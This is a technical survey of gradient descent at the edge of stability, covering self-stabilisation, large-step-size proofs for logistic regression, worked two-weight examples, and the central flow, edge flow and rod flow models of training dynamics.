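Convergence proofs based on smoothness assume that the sharpness along the path stays below 2/η. At the edge of stability the sharpness exceeds this bound, so the proofs do not apply. Requiring the bound only near the path does not help, because the sharpness exceeds it there too. *Edge Flow* (2026) points out that without the descent lemma, the overall course of training is hard to analyse even on convex losses.

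Cohen and colleagues found that the updates did not avoid the sharp directions in two small convolutional networks. They measured how fast the gradient changed along each update. This rate was close to zero before the threshold, then jumped to 2/η and stayed there. Both networks settled at the same rate, although only one used batch normalisation. This counts against an influential proposal that batch normalisation speeds up training by making the loss smoother along the path.

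At the edge of stability, full-batch gradient descent on a neural network raises the loss on some steps. Other analyses conclude that the loss falls at every step, so at least one of their assumptions must fail at practical step sizes.

Cohen and colleagues tested the local quadratic model by replacing the real loss with its second-order Taylor approximation at six points in a run and continuing gradient descent on the approximation. For runs started from the three points before the edge of stability, the real and approximate loss curves almost coincided, but from the three points at the edge, the run on the approximation quickly diverged while the real loss kept falling. The quadratic model thus predicts where instability begins and how the oscillation first grows, but not what happens next. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a modified version, perhaps one that ignores certain directions,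 would remain accurate.

Cohen and colleagues tested the rule η = 1/sharpness on the small tanh network by recomputing the sharpness during training and adjusting the step size to match. The loss fell at every step, but training was slower than with the step size fixed at the initial value of 1/sharpness, even though the fixed-step run soon became unstable. The fixed step size was also faster when they raised the numerator from 1 to 1.9, just below the stability limit. The adjusted steps shrink as the sharpness rises, and because the run stays stable, nothing stops the sharpness from rising further. The test covers only one network, but it makes it less likely that a variable step size would avoid the slower training that comes with staying stable.

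### Whether instability speeds up training

These experiments show that large steps are worth taking despite the instability, but not whether the instability itself helps. The clearest proofs on this question are for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the two-class loss from the discussion of margins.

In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) assume that inputs have length at most 1 and that the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector of length 1 gives every example a margin of at least γ > 0. The loss is convex with curvature at most ¼, so the descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls at every step if the step size is below 8. The loss has no minimum, because scaling up a weight vector that classifies every example correctly brings the loss closer to zero without ever reaching it.

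A much larger step size eventually becomes safe, because the curvature falls with the loss. An example to which the classifier gives probability p of the correct class adds at most p(1 − p) to the average that bounds the sharpness. Since

p(1 − p) ≤ 1 − p ≤ −ln p

and −ln p is the loss on that example, the sharpness can never exceed the training loss. Once the loss is below 1/η, the sharpness is too. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove that from then on the loss falls at every step.

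For a given dataset, they show that the unstable phase lasts at most a number of steps proportional to η. After t further steps, the loss is at most about 1/(ηt), ignoring logarithmic factors. In a run of T steps, setting η to a suitable multiple of T leaves at least half the steps for the stable phase and reduces the loss to about 1/T². They also construct a dataset of two examples on which any run with a fixed step size whose loss never rises has a loss of at least c/T after T steps, for some constant c. Taking ten times as many steps can therefore reduce the loss about a hundredfold if η grows in proportion to T, but only about tenfold if the loss must never rise.

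Later papers prove that the length of the unstable phase grows more slowly with the step size η than earlier bounds allowed. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, show that in two dimensions the length does not grow with η once η is large enough. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that in any dimension it grows at most as a power of ln η, with an exponent that depends on the data. For a margin of 0.1 and data that vary in at least 114 independent directions, the exponent in their bound exceeds 200, so the new bound improves on the old one only at step sizes far beyond any practical value.

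Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, extend the analysis to many classes. They show that when the step size η is extremely large, the weights divided by η follow almost the same path as in a version of the perceptron, an algorithm from 1958 that corrects its weights only in response to misclassified or tied examples. This version classifies n separable examples correctly after at most about 4n/γ² steps. Gradient descent with a large enough η does the same, and its loss at that point shrinks exponentially as η grows, so it can reach any target loss in a fixed number of steps.

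In this extreme case, much of the gain comes from a larger η scaling up the weights of a classifier that already labels every training example correctly. This lowers the loss without changing any predictions.

*Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the logistic loss, which gives it a finite minimum. The condition number κ is then about 1/λ. Stable gradient descent needs on the order of κ steps to reach a given accuracy, and the paper gives a dataset on which no fixed-step run with a steadily falling loss can do much better. If λ is small enough, a step size of about 1/√λ reduces the number of steps to the order of √κ, as Nesterov momentum does. For λ = 0.0001, that means on the order of 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and the factor for accuracy. The penalty also limits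 the step size. Under further assumptions on the data, gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point once the step size η is well above 1/(λ ln(1/λ)).

All these speed-ups require separable data. Meng and colleagues showed in 2024 that on non-separable data, large steps can make gradient descent cycle forever. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues also cover two-layer networks, but only very wide ones in the lazy regime, where progressive sharpening hardly occurs. They state that their theory does not explain why sharpness rises.

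The proofs also do not show that oscillation is useful in itself. The lower bounds for runs with a steadily falling loss apply only to fixed step sizes. For separable logistic regression, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues cite earlier methods that increase the step size as the loss falls. These methods converge faster than ordinary gradient descent, and the loss never rises. The benefit there comes from the large steps, and using them from the start causes the oscillation.

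Oscillation may play a larger role in neural networks. The curvature of the logistic loss falls as training succeeds, which allows larger steps. A network tends to sharpen instead, so gradient descent has to take ever smaller steps to avoid instability. At the edge of stability, oscillation along the sharpest direction pushes the sharpness back down, which keeps it near 2/η and allows the same step size to be used throughout.

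## Why training at the edge does not diverge

In a quadratic approximation of the loss, the curvature is constant, so even a large oscillation cannot lower the sharpness that causes it. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, found that the next term of the Taylor expansion, the cubic term, allows the oscillation to lower the sharpness. They called this effect self-stabilisation.

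### The term that lowers the sharpness

Let u be the top eigenvector, with length one, and let w̄ be a point on the floor of the valley, where the gradient has no component along u. Suppose that the weights are a distance q up one wall, at w̄ + qu. The gradient there is

∇L(w̄ + qu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + qSu + ½q²∇S

The first two terms already appear in the quadratic model. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It contains ∇S because the sharpness is the second derivative of the loss along u, so differentiating once more gives the gradient of the sharpness. (The eigenvector also turns as the weights move, but this has no first-order effect on S as long as the top eigenvalue is unique.)

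The second term changes sign whenever the weights cross the valley, so its effect nearly cancels over two steps. The third term does not cancel, because q² is positive on both sides. Each update therefore includes −½ηq²∇S, a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness. Averaging the loss over the two walls leads to the same conclusion, since the average is about L(w̄) + ½q²S(w̄). A run that keeps bouncing between the walls therefore descends on the loss plus a penalty on sharpness.

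### The four-stage cycle

Write d = S − 2/η for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the threshold. In a simplified setting, Damian and colleagues reduce the motion to two equations:

qₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηdₜ)qₜ

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + η(α − ½βqₜ²)

The first is the rule for a quadratic with sharpness 2/η + d. In the second, α = −∇Lᵀ∇S is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β = ‖∇S‖² is the strength of the new term. Together they produce a cycle:

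1. While the oscillation is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, each step enlarges the oscillation by a factor of 1 + ηd.
3. When |q| exceeds √(2α/β), the new term outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until the sharpness is back at 2/η.
4. Below 2/η the oscillation shrinks. It eventually becomes too small to hold the sharpness down, and the cycle begins again.

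After a change of variables, these equations approximate the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey, with the oscillation as the predator. The swings in a cycle are larger if the oscillation was very small when the sharpness crossed the threshold, because the sharpness then has longer to rise before the oscillation is large enough to stop it. The equations also have an equilibrium at |q| = √(2α/β) and d = 0, where the weights cross the valley by the same distance at every step.

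### The constrained path

This cycle involves only the directions u and ∇S. To describe progress in the other directions, Damian and colleagues define a constrained path. Each step along it is an ordinary gradient step followed by a move to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along u. At the edge, this is roughly equivalent to removing the gradient's component along ∇S.

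Their theorem states that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent stays close to this path, at a distance of roughly √(2α/β). The loss of gradient descent exceeds the loss on the path by about q²/η. The path is stable, so the loss on it falls at every step, while q²/η rises and falls within limits. This explains why the training loss is uneven from step to step but falls over longer stretches. It also suggests that large steps remain efficient because the constraint blocks movement in very few directions. When Damian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10, large fixed steps were much faster than steps set by the rule η = 1/sharpness, as in the earlier test on a small tanh network.

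The guarantee holds for a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, where ε = η√α. Near the equilibrium, one cycle of the two equations takes about 4.4/ε steps, so the guarantee covers a time comparable to one cycle, not a whole training run. Damian and colleagues say the guarantee does not prove convergence.

The agreement lasted longer in experiments, which used a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small Transformer, all trained with squared error. The equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path, while gradient flow moved steadily away from the path gradient descent took. After a few cycles, the runs settled near the equilibrium.

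The theorem's main assumptions vary in how well the evidence supports them:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sharpness tends to rise along the constrained path (α > 0) | Held in six combinations of network and loss, but has no general explanation |
| Only one eigenvalue is near the threshold | Imposed by stopping each run when the second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η |
| Fourth derivatives are small compared with third derivatives | Often fails for ResNet-18 and for the logistic loss |
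| ∇L and ∇S are far from perpendicular, and ∇S is about as large as the third derivatives allow | Consistent with measurements along the path |
| Curvature and third derivatives are mild in directions other than u | Consistent with measurements along the path |

Where the fourth derivatives were too large, Damian and colleagues replaced the parabola along u with the measured shape of the loss. The modified equations followed training in every setting they tried. Cohen and colleagues had been puzzled that the sharpness sits further above 2/η with the cross-entropy loss, and Damian and colleagues offer an explanation. To jump from q to −q in one step, the weights need a slope of 2q/η at q, whatever the shape of the loss. If the slope grows faster than a parabola's, the curvature at q is greater than the slope divided by q, and therefore greater than 2/η. In their experiments, the loss along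 u was usually shallower than a parabola when instability began and became steeper later.

The constrained path can also fail to reach a useful solution. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Kreisler and colleagues that, in some networks with one unit per layer and a single input, the permitted points form separate pieces. A path confined to one piece cannot lower the loss smoothly to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that their own model, with two inputs, has a well-behaved permitted region, so the problem may be limited to very simple networks.

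### Damping and several unstable directions

In the two simplified equations, cycles repeat without shrinking, but in real networks they usually die down. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies this difference with a loss g + εh, where g is a steep valley and εh is a slight slope along it. Gradient descent then oscillates from one step to the next, a cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and noticeable progress along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Berthier uses this separation of timescales to derive an averaged equation for the path, the central flow, but the derivation is formal and does not prove convergence.

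In a small example with g = ½(y + ζx)x², the same calculation shows that cycles shrink if ζ² is above 2/9 and grow if it is below. The number ζ measures how lopsided the valley's cross-section is. Networks with one eigenvalue at the edge always seem to damp their cycles, but Berthier does not determine which property of their losses is responsible.

Damian and colleagues left open the case of several unstable eigenvalues. Berthier's analysis suggests why the fluctuations persist in that case. The oscillation has to offset progressive sharpening in each unstable direction and in their combinations, but at any moment it points along a single line. One fixed line can rarely offset all of this sharpening in the right proportions, so the oscillation must keep changing direction to do so on average. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was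 at the edge and grew again when a second reached it.

Self-stabilisation can also come too late. When Berthier removed the slight slope across the valley from the small example, the oscillation nearly vanished before the sharpness reached the threshold of 2/η. The sharpness then rose far above 2/η before the oscillation grew back, and the correction was so strong that the run diverged. Berthier conjectures that the averaged equation needs some disturbance across the valley, which noise or rounding errors could also provide.

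### The two-weight model with finite steps

The loss L = ½(xy − 1)² allows an exact calculation. With r = xy − 1, one step takes x to x − ηry and y to y − ηrx. After squaring both and subtracting, the terms −2ηrxy cancel. The imbalance C = x² − y² therefore changes according to

Cₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²rₜ²)Cₜ

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance C, but finite steps shrink it whenever the error r, positive or negative, is nonzero and |ηr| is below √2. The minimum with imbalance C has sharpness √(C² + 4), so oscillation moves the weights towards flatter minima.

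For small oscillations, this is equivalent to the effect of the cubic term. A displacement q along the top eigenvector changes the output by about q√S, so r² ≈ Sq². With ηS ≈ 2, each step shrinks C by a fraction 2ηq², which lowers S by 2ηq²C²/S. Along the curve of minima, S changes by 2C/√S per unit of distance. The cubic term lowers S by ½ηq² times the square of this slope, which is the same amount.

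With η = 0.8, the threshold is 2.5. Suppose training starts at C = 2 with an output of 0.9. The minimum with C = 2 has sharpness 2.83, which is above the threshold, so it is unstable. A minimum is stable only if √(C² + 4) is at most 2.5, so C must fall to 1.5 or less.

| Step | Output xy | Loss | Imbalance C | Sharpness of the minimum with this C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
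| 1 | 1.121 | 0.007 | 1.99 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.029 | 1.90 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 1.254 | 0.032 | 1.83 | 2.71 |
| 8 | 0.644 | 0.063 | 1.54 | 2.52 |
| 9 | 1.268 | 0.036 | 1.42 | 2.45 |
| 12 | 0.790 | 0.022 | 1.24 | 2.35 |
| 20 | 0.951 | 0.001 | 1.15 | 2.30 |

The error changes sign at every step. The loss peaks at step 8 at about 13 times its initial value, and the next step takes C below 1.5. The oscillation then dies out, and the run converges to a minimum with C ≈ 1.14 and a sharpness of 2.30. The burst happens only once because the gradient is zero at the minima, so nothing pushes the sharpness up again.

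This process can correct only a limited amount of excess sharpness. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (Moon, 2026) describes an exact boundary found by Liang and Montúfar. For η below 1, it separates starting points that almost all lead to a minimum from those that almost all lead to divergence. Close to a minimum, the boundary lies at a sharpness of 4/η. With η = 0.8, runs that start beside a minimum with sharpness between 2.5 and 5 therefore settle at a flatter one, while runs that start beside a minimum with sharpness above 5 diverge.

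### Litman's telescoping sum

Self-stabilisation describes what happens near the edge. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, seeks a reason why training should arrive there from any starting point. Let Δₖ be step number k, and let cₖ be the average curvature of the loss along it, with more weight on the start of the step. By Taylor's theorem, the loss changes by exactly ∇LᵀΔₖ + ½cₖ‖Δₖ‖². In gradient descent ∇L = −Δₖ/η, so this equals −½‖Δₖ‖²(2/η − cₖ). Adding up K steps cancels all the intermediate losses and leaves

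Σₖ ‖Δₖ‖²(2/η − cₖ) = 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K))

Let E be the sum of the squared step lengths. Dividing by E shows that the average of cₖ, weighted by squared step length, equals 2/η minus twice the loss drop divided by E. If the loss stays bounded and E grows without limit, this average must approach 2/η. The average approached this value in Litman's experiments on a small network at four step sizes.

If the loss has a lower bound, however, the condition that E grows without limit already rules out any run in which cₖ stays below 2/η by at least some fixed margin. In such a run, every step would lower the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the step's squared length. Since the loss can fall by only a finite amount, E would have to be finite.

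For example, on a quadratic with curvature 1, with η = 0.1 and a starting point at distance 1 from the minimum, the loss drops by 0.5 and E is about 0.053. The formula correctly gives an average curvature of 20 − 19 = 1, but the curvature never moves towards the threshold of 20. The identity therefore cannot by itself explain why the sharpness of neural networks rises.

The result constrains the Hessian's largest eigenvalue only through an inequality, although Litman also presents it as an exact forcing. Somewhere between each pair of consecutive iterates, the curvature in the direction of the step equals cₖ, so the sharpness at that point is at least cₖ. This sets no upper bound on the sharpness and does not show that it rises over time. In the two-weight run above, the weighted average is 2.49, almost exactly the threshold, but the run ends at a sharpness of 2.30. The long steps taken during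 the burst dominate the average.

The argument also does not explain why training stays finite, because it assumes that the run is bounded. Litman proves that when the curvature along a step exceeds 2/η, the next step is longer, and concludes that a bounded run cannot remain above the threshold. Litman acknowledges that the theorems do not predict how long a run stays at the edge or how the loss falls there.

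A related bound is more useful in practice because it does not require computing the Hessian. If two steps nearly return the weights to where they started, the curvature along the first step must be close to 2/η. In one of Litman's networks, the net distance moved over two steps fell to about 0.15 times the length of one step, so the curvature was within 7.5% of 2/η.

### What solvable models establish

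With a single weight, there is no valley floor to drift along, so only the shape of the loss can stop the oscillation from growing. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, for symmetric losses whose curvature decreases away from the minimum, gradient descent from almost every starting point ends up alternating between two points (a period-two orbit).

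The two-weight model behaves in the same way when its step size is too large for any minimum to be stable. If x = y, each step takes x to (1 + η)x − ηx³, a map that *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses exactly. Above η = 1, even the flattest minimum, with sharpness 2, is unstable, and a period-two orbit appears around it. Moon proves that for η between 1 and about 1.24, almost every starting point in an explicit region leads to such an orbit, even if x and y differ at first. At η = 1.1, the output ends up alternating between about 0.66 and 1.25, so the run does not diverge, but its loss never falls below 0.03.

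To reach a minimum, a run needs both a limit on the oscillation and a drift towards lower sharpness. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves convergence for losses of the form l(xy) when

3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ > 0

at the minimum of l. The output first settles into an orbit around the minimum. The sum x² + y² then slowly shrinks, the orbit narrows, and the run converges with a sharpness just under 2/η. The condition covers binary cross-entropy, but not the squared error, for which the expression is zero. This fits the run above, which ended well below the threshold, at 2.30 instead of just under 2.5.

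*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends the idea to losses with any number of weights and a continuous set of minima. A similar condition on third and fourth derivatives ensures a stable orbit across the valley, and the cubic term produces the drift along it. The theorem covers only runs that start close to a minimum whose sharpness is exactly 2/η, whereas networks often reach the edge while their loss is still high. Gan also notes that nobody has explained why the condition should hold in practical networks.

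In the one-weight models, the size of the oscillation depends on the shape of the walls, whereas in Damian and colleagues' theory of self-stabilisation, its equilibrium size is √(2α/β) whatever the shape, because only that amplitude can offset progressive sharpening. The measurements favour drift as the main mechanism in networks that are still sharpening. Walls that flatten outwards cannot fully explain why training stays at the edge, since it stayed there after the walls had become steeper than a parabola.

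Liu and colleagues prove that self-stabilisation follows sharpening in their three-weight network. From a restricted set of starting points, the sharpness rises above 2.37/η and then falls below 2/η + η. It never exceeds 4.71/η, and the loss converges to zero. The oscillation is almost entirely in the weight for the irrelevant input, while the weight for the relevant input grows at every step. The proof requires a cap on the oscillating weight, which ordinary gradient descent does not have. The cycle repeats in simulations, but Liu and colleagues do not prove this.

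*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* shows a different way for training to become stable. The network has two ReLU units and must separate the point 0 from the points −1 and 1, which no linear classifier can do. No finite weights minimise its loss. Under conditions on the initial weights that allow step sizes above the stability threshold, the loss eventually falls in proportion to 1/(ηt) after t steps of size η. As in logistic regression, the curvature shrinks along with the loss, so training becomes stable without moving to a flatter minimum. Other initial weights lead to a region where both units output zero on all three examples. The weights stay finite there, but the units receive no gradient and the loss cannot fall below 1.91.

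## Central flows and other equations for the path of training

The cycles of self-stabilisation are hard to follow step by step, because when k eigenvalues are at the threshold, on the order of k² quantities interact, often chaotically. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen and colleagues therefore look for a differential equation that describes only the path averaged over the oscillations. One can use this smooth path to calculate, for example, how fast the loss is falling. This is hard to estimate from a single gradient at the edge of stability, because that gradient mostly points across the valley.

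### Where gradient flow and its corrections fail

While the sharpness is below the stability threshold, gradient flow describes gradient descent well, and nobody has explained why. Proven bounds on the distance between the two paths grow exponentially with time, at a rate that depends on the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue. Cohen and colleagues find these bounds far too pessimistic. At the edge of stability the paths separate, because gradient descent starts to oscillate, which holds the sharpness down, and gradient flow has no such oscillation.

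In 2021 Barrett and Dherin, and separately Smith and colleagues, proposed a correction for finite steps. It replaces the loss with L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², which penalises the squared gradient norm. On a quadratic, the corrected flow multiplies the error along a direction of curvature a by e^(−ηa − (ηa)²/2) in the time of one step. Gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηa, and

ln(1 − ηa) = −ηa − (ηa)²/2 − (ηa)³/3 − …

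so the penalty supplies the second term of the series. For the earlier quadratic with curvatures 1 and 20, at η = 0.09, the factors per step are:

| Curvature | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow with gradient-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| 20 | −0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The correction works very well along the flat direction but increases the error along the sharp one. The series converges only when ηa is below 1. Above 1, gradient descent overshoots and its factor is negative, whereas the exponential of a real number is always positive. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. The penalty improved slightly on gradient flow while training was stable, but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the error arises. Rosca and colleagues (2023) allow complex numbers, whose exponentials can be negative, but their flow does not follow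 the long-term path at the edge either.

Stochastic differential equations, a common model of minibatch training, add random noise to gradient flow. At full batch the noise disappears, leaving only gradient flow, so these equations cannot be accurate for every combination of batch size and step size. Their solutions also oscillate, so even an accurate solution would have to be averaged to show the lasting effect of the oscillations.

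### Deriving the central flow

Suppose that one eigenvalue has reached the threshold. Write each iterate as wₜ = w̄ₜ + xₜu, where w̄ₜ is the time-averaged position, u is the top eigenvector and xₜ is a displacement that averages to zero. The averaged position moves by −η times the averaged gradient. In the cubic expansion behind self-stabilisation, the term proportional to xₜ averages to zero, but the term ½xₜ²∇S does not. Let σ² be the average of xₜ², which is the variance of the oscillation. If each step counts as one unit of time, the averaged path obeys

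dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This is gradient flow with a sharpness penalty of strength ½σ². The averaging assumes the oscillation is fast compared with everything else. It also leaves out the smaller swings along ∇S that make the sharpness fluctuate.

To find σ², Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. With α = −∇Lᵀ∇S for the rate of progressive sharpening and β = ‖∇S‖², as before, the sharpness changes along the flow at the rate

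dS/dt = η(α − ½βσ²)

Only σ² = 2α/β makes this zero. The equations of Damian and colleagues give the same value, since their equilibrium has an oscillation of size √(2α/β). If α is negative, gradient flow already lowers the sharpness, so the variance σ² is zero and the path follows gradient flow away from the edge.

Substituting σ² into the flow gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇Lᵀ∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The bracketed term is the loss gradient without its component along ∇S. The central flow therefore matches gradient flow while the sharpness is below 2/η, and when the sharpness reaches 2/η, it follows only the component of gradient flow that leaves the sharpness unchanged.

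An example from Berthier shows this in three dimensions. The weight x gives the position across a steep valley, and the weights y₁ and y₂ give the position along its floor. On the floor, the loss is −0.01y₁ and the sharpness is 3 plus the distance from the origin. At η = 0.3 the threshold is 6.67, so the permitted part of the floor is a disc of radius 3.67. Starting inside the disc, the central flow moves straight in the direction of increasing y₁ until it reaches the edge. It then follows the edge to y₁ = 3.67, y₂ = 0, where the loss is lowest in the disc.

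At the point on the circle 60° before the end, α = 0.005 and β = 1, so σ² = 0.01 and the typical displacement across the valley is 0.1. The flow moves at 87% of gradient flow's speed there. When Berthier made the slope along the floor 10 and then 100 times gentler, the iterates of gradient descent came closer and closer to the flow's path.

With several eigenvalues at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ takes the place of σ². The penalty becomes ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩, where ⟨H, Σ⟩ multiplies the corresponding entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. Three conditions determine Σ:

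- No eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η.
- The oscillation lies entirely within the span of the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue equals 2/η.
- Σ has no negative eigenvalues, since it is a covariance matrix.

Finding Σ means solving a semidefinite complementarity problem, which is convex and has a unique solution. When every eigenvalue is below the threshold 2/η, the solution is Σ = 0, so the same equation covers the earlier phase of gradient flow. It also lets an eigenvalue that has reached the threshold drop back below it, which would be impossible if the equation held every such eigenvalue at 2/η.

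The constrained path of Damian and colleagues must meet a condition on the gradient along the top eigenvector. In very simple networks, the set of points the path is allowed to visit can split into separate pieces, and the path can get stuck in one of them. The central flow avoids this problem because it sets no such condition.

### Tests on neural networks

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow side by side from the same weights. For image classification, they used a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on a subset of CIFAR-10. For a synthetic sorting task, they used a Transformer, the older recurrent LSTM, and Mamba, a recent alternative to the Transformer. They tested each network with both squared error and cross-entropy.

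The derivation imposes the flow's constant sharpness of 2/η, so that constancy is not evidence for the flow. The flow's predictions of the path through weight space and the size of the oscillations can test it. In a Vision Transformer trained at η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900 and the second at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout, but moved far from gradient flow. Gradient flow was the closer of the two only just after the first crossing, because the central flow applies its sharpness penalty at once, whereas gradient descent first has to build up an oscillation.

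Later in the same run, three eigenvalues were at the threshold. The displacement along each eigenvector of Σ looked erratic, but its smoothed square matched the corresponding eigenvalue of Σ. The oscillations thus seem to affect the long-term path mainly through their covariance.

The flow also predicts the training loss. As in the theory of Damian and colleagues, an oscillation with variance σ² adds σ²/η to the loss on the valley floor. Summed over all the oscillating directions, this gives

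average training loss ≈ L(w(t)) + tr(Σ)/η

where tr(Σ) is the total variance. At the 60° point in Berthier's example, the extra term is 0.01/0.3 ≈ 0.033. This is more than the 0.018 by which the loss on the floor can still fall. The gradient is even more lopsided. The oscillation contributes 4σ²/η² ≈ 0.44 to its average squared length, and the slope along the floor contributes 0.0001.

In the network experiments, the formula closely matched the smoothed loss curve. The flow's own loss, L(w(t)), corresponds roughly to the loss at an average of recent weights, or to the loss after a cut in the step size. Cohen and colleagues prove that the flow's loss never rises, which makes it a better measure of progress than the training loss.

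The smoothed training loss has no such guarantee. In Berthier's example, the flow meets the circle at an angle closer and closer to 90° as it nears the end, so σ² grows. Between the 60° point and the end, the loss on the floor falls from −0.018 to −0.037, but the average training loss given by the formula rises from 0.015 to 0.030, so someone watching only the loss curve would conclude that training was making the network worse.

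### The two effects of the step size

Changing the step size η of gradient descent changes both how fast training goes and which solution it reaches. The central flow separates these effects. The step size multiplies the gradient in the flow's equation, which affects only the speed along the path. It also sets a limit of 2/η on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which determines the region of weight space the path may enter.

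In Berthier's example, raising η from 0.3 to 0.4 makes the flow a third faster but shrinks the disc's radius from 3.67 to 2, which raises the lowest reachable loss from −0.037 to −0.020. So in principle a larger step can help or hurt. In full-batch training of neural networks, Cohen and colleagues usually saw larger steps lower the loss faster, as long as the run did not diverge, so the gain in speed seems to be the stronger effect.

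The central flow also helps show whether the oscillation itself speeds up training. At the same point and step size, gradient flow would lower the loss at the rate η‖∇L‖². The central flow can never lower it faster, because it uses only part of the gradient. In plain gradient descent, reducing sharpness therefore slows progress at any given moment, though it keeps the step size usable.

### Where the central flow becomes inaccurate

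The central flow is derived heuristically, and the evidence for it is experimental. Its accuracy falls as the step size grows. Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network at three step sizes and found that the error built up fastest at the largest. The predicted loss curves remained accurate at the largest step size, but the network's output on a test image differed visibly between the flow and gradient descent. At very large step sizes, gradient descent sometimes diverges partway through training, although the flow never does.

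Other errors come from the shape of the loss. Where terms beyond the cubic one in the loss's Taylor expansion matter, the flow's estimate of Σ is slightly wrong, and the error accumulates. Very large spikes can also throw training off the predicted path. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, and Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. Kinks in the network also cause errors. The flow became less accurate as Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a network's activation function from GELU, which is smooth, to ReLU.

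Simulating the flow takes a lot of computation, because each step requires the top eigenvectors and a number of third derivatives that grows as the square of the number of unstable eigenvalues. This restricted the tests to small networks and datasets.

The paper also leaves out momentum and minibatches. Minibatches may be the harder case, because random sampling may leave no single smooth path for the weights to oscillate around. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an equation might still predict the loss or the network's outputs, even if it could not predict the weights.

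### Later derivations and rival flows

The original derivation does not specify how long to average for, or in what limit the flow becomes exact. The usual limit of small step sizes does not help, because the sharpness then always stays below 2/η. Berthier's derivation specifies both. At a fixed η, the flow becomes exact as the slope along the valley becomes ever gentler, and σ² is the average of the squared oscillation over one cycle of self-stabilisation. Berthier has to assume that the limiting path never enters the region above 2/η, so the result does not explain why training stays out of that region.

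Other models keep the cycles instead of averaging over them. *Edge Flow* has three coupled equations. The centre of the oscillation follows the average of the gradients at its two ends, and the direction of the oscillation turns towards the top eigenvector. The size x of the oscillation, with time again counted in steps, obeys

dx/dt = (ηS − 2)x

which is the growth rule of the self-stabilisation cycle in continuous time. The sharpness settles near 2/η without any condition that holds it there. At its coarsest setting, the model takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent.

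*Edge Flow* compares edge flow with the central flow on a convolutional network trained with 1,000 images. Both flows tracked the weights and loss of gradient descent. Edge flow also reproduced the overshoot in sharpness when an eigenvalue first reaches the threshold, which the central flow leaves out. In weight space, however, the two flows were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent, so modelling the cycles made little difference to the predicted path.

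The extra detail is more useful for understanding loss spikes. In a small fully connected network, edge flow produced a spike when its numerical steps were as long as those of gradient descent. With steps one eighth as long, the spike disappeared while self-stabilisation continued as before. This suggests that the spike occurs because the longer steps are too coarse to follow the sudden turn towards lower sharpness. A larger minimum oscillation also reduced the spike, because the correction then began sooner.

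*Rod Flow* (2026), an earlier model by Eric Regis and Sinho Chewi, treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod whose midpoint, length and direction change smoothly. The first version could not follow the transition to the edge. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, correct this and derive both the rod flow and the central flow from a function of two points that Litman had introduced:

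A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

This function's derivative with respect to w is zero exactly when a gradient step from w lands on w′, and the same holds with the two points exchanged. Its critical points are therefore the pairs for which gradient descent either stays at one point or alternates between two. The corrected rod flow moves the midpoint of w and w′ downhill on this function and the half-difference (w − w′)/2 uphill. Regis and Chewi derive the central flow by replacing the loss with its local quadratic approximation and choosing the covariance that keeps the sharpness within its limit.

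This common origin explains how the two models can agree even though a rod points in one direction at a time and Σ covers every unstable direction at once. In a network with two eigenvalues at the threshold, the rod swung back and forth between their directions. Regis and Chewi compared the rod's covariance with Σ on a scale where 0 means identical and values near 1 mean very different. The distance was 0.69 for a single step and 0.06 when the covariance was averaged over 250 steps.

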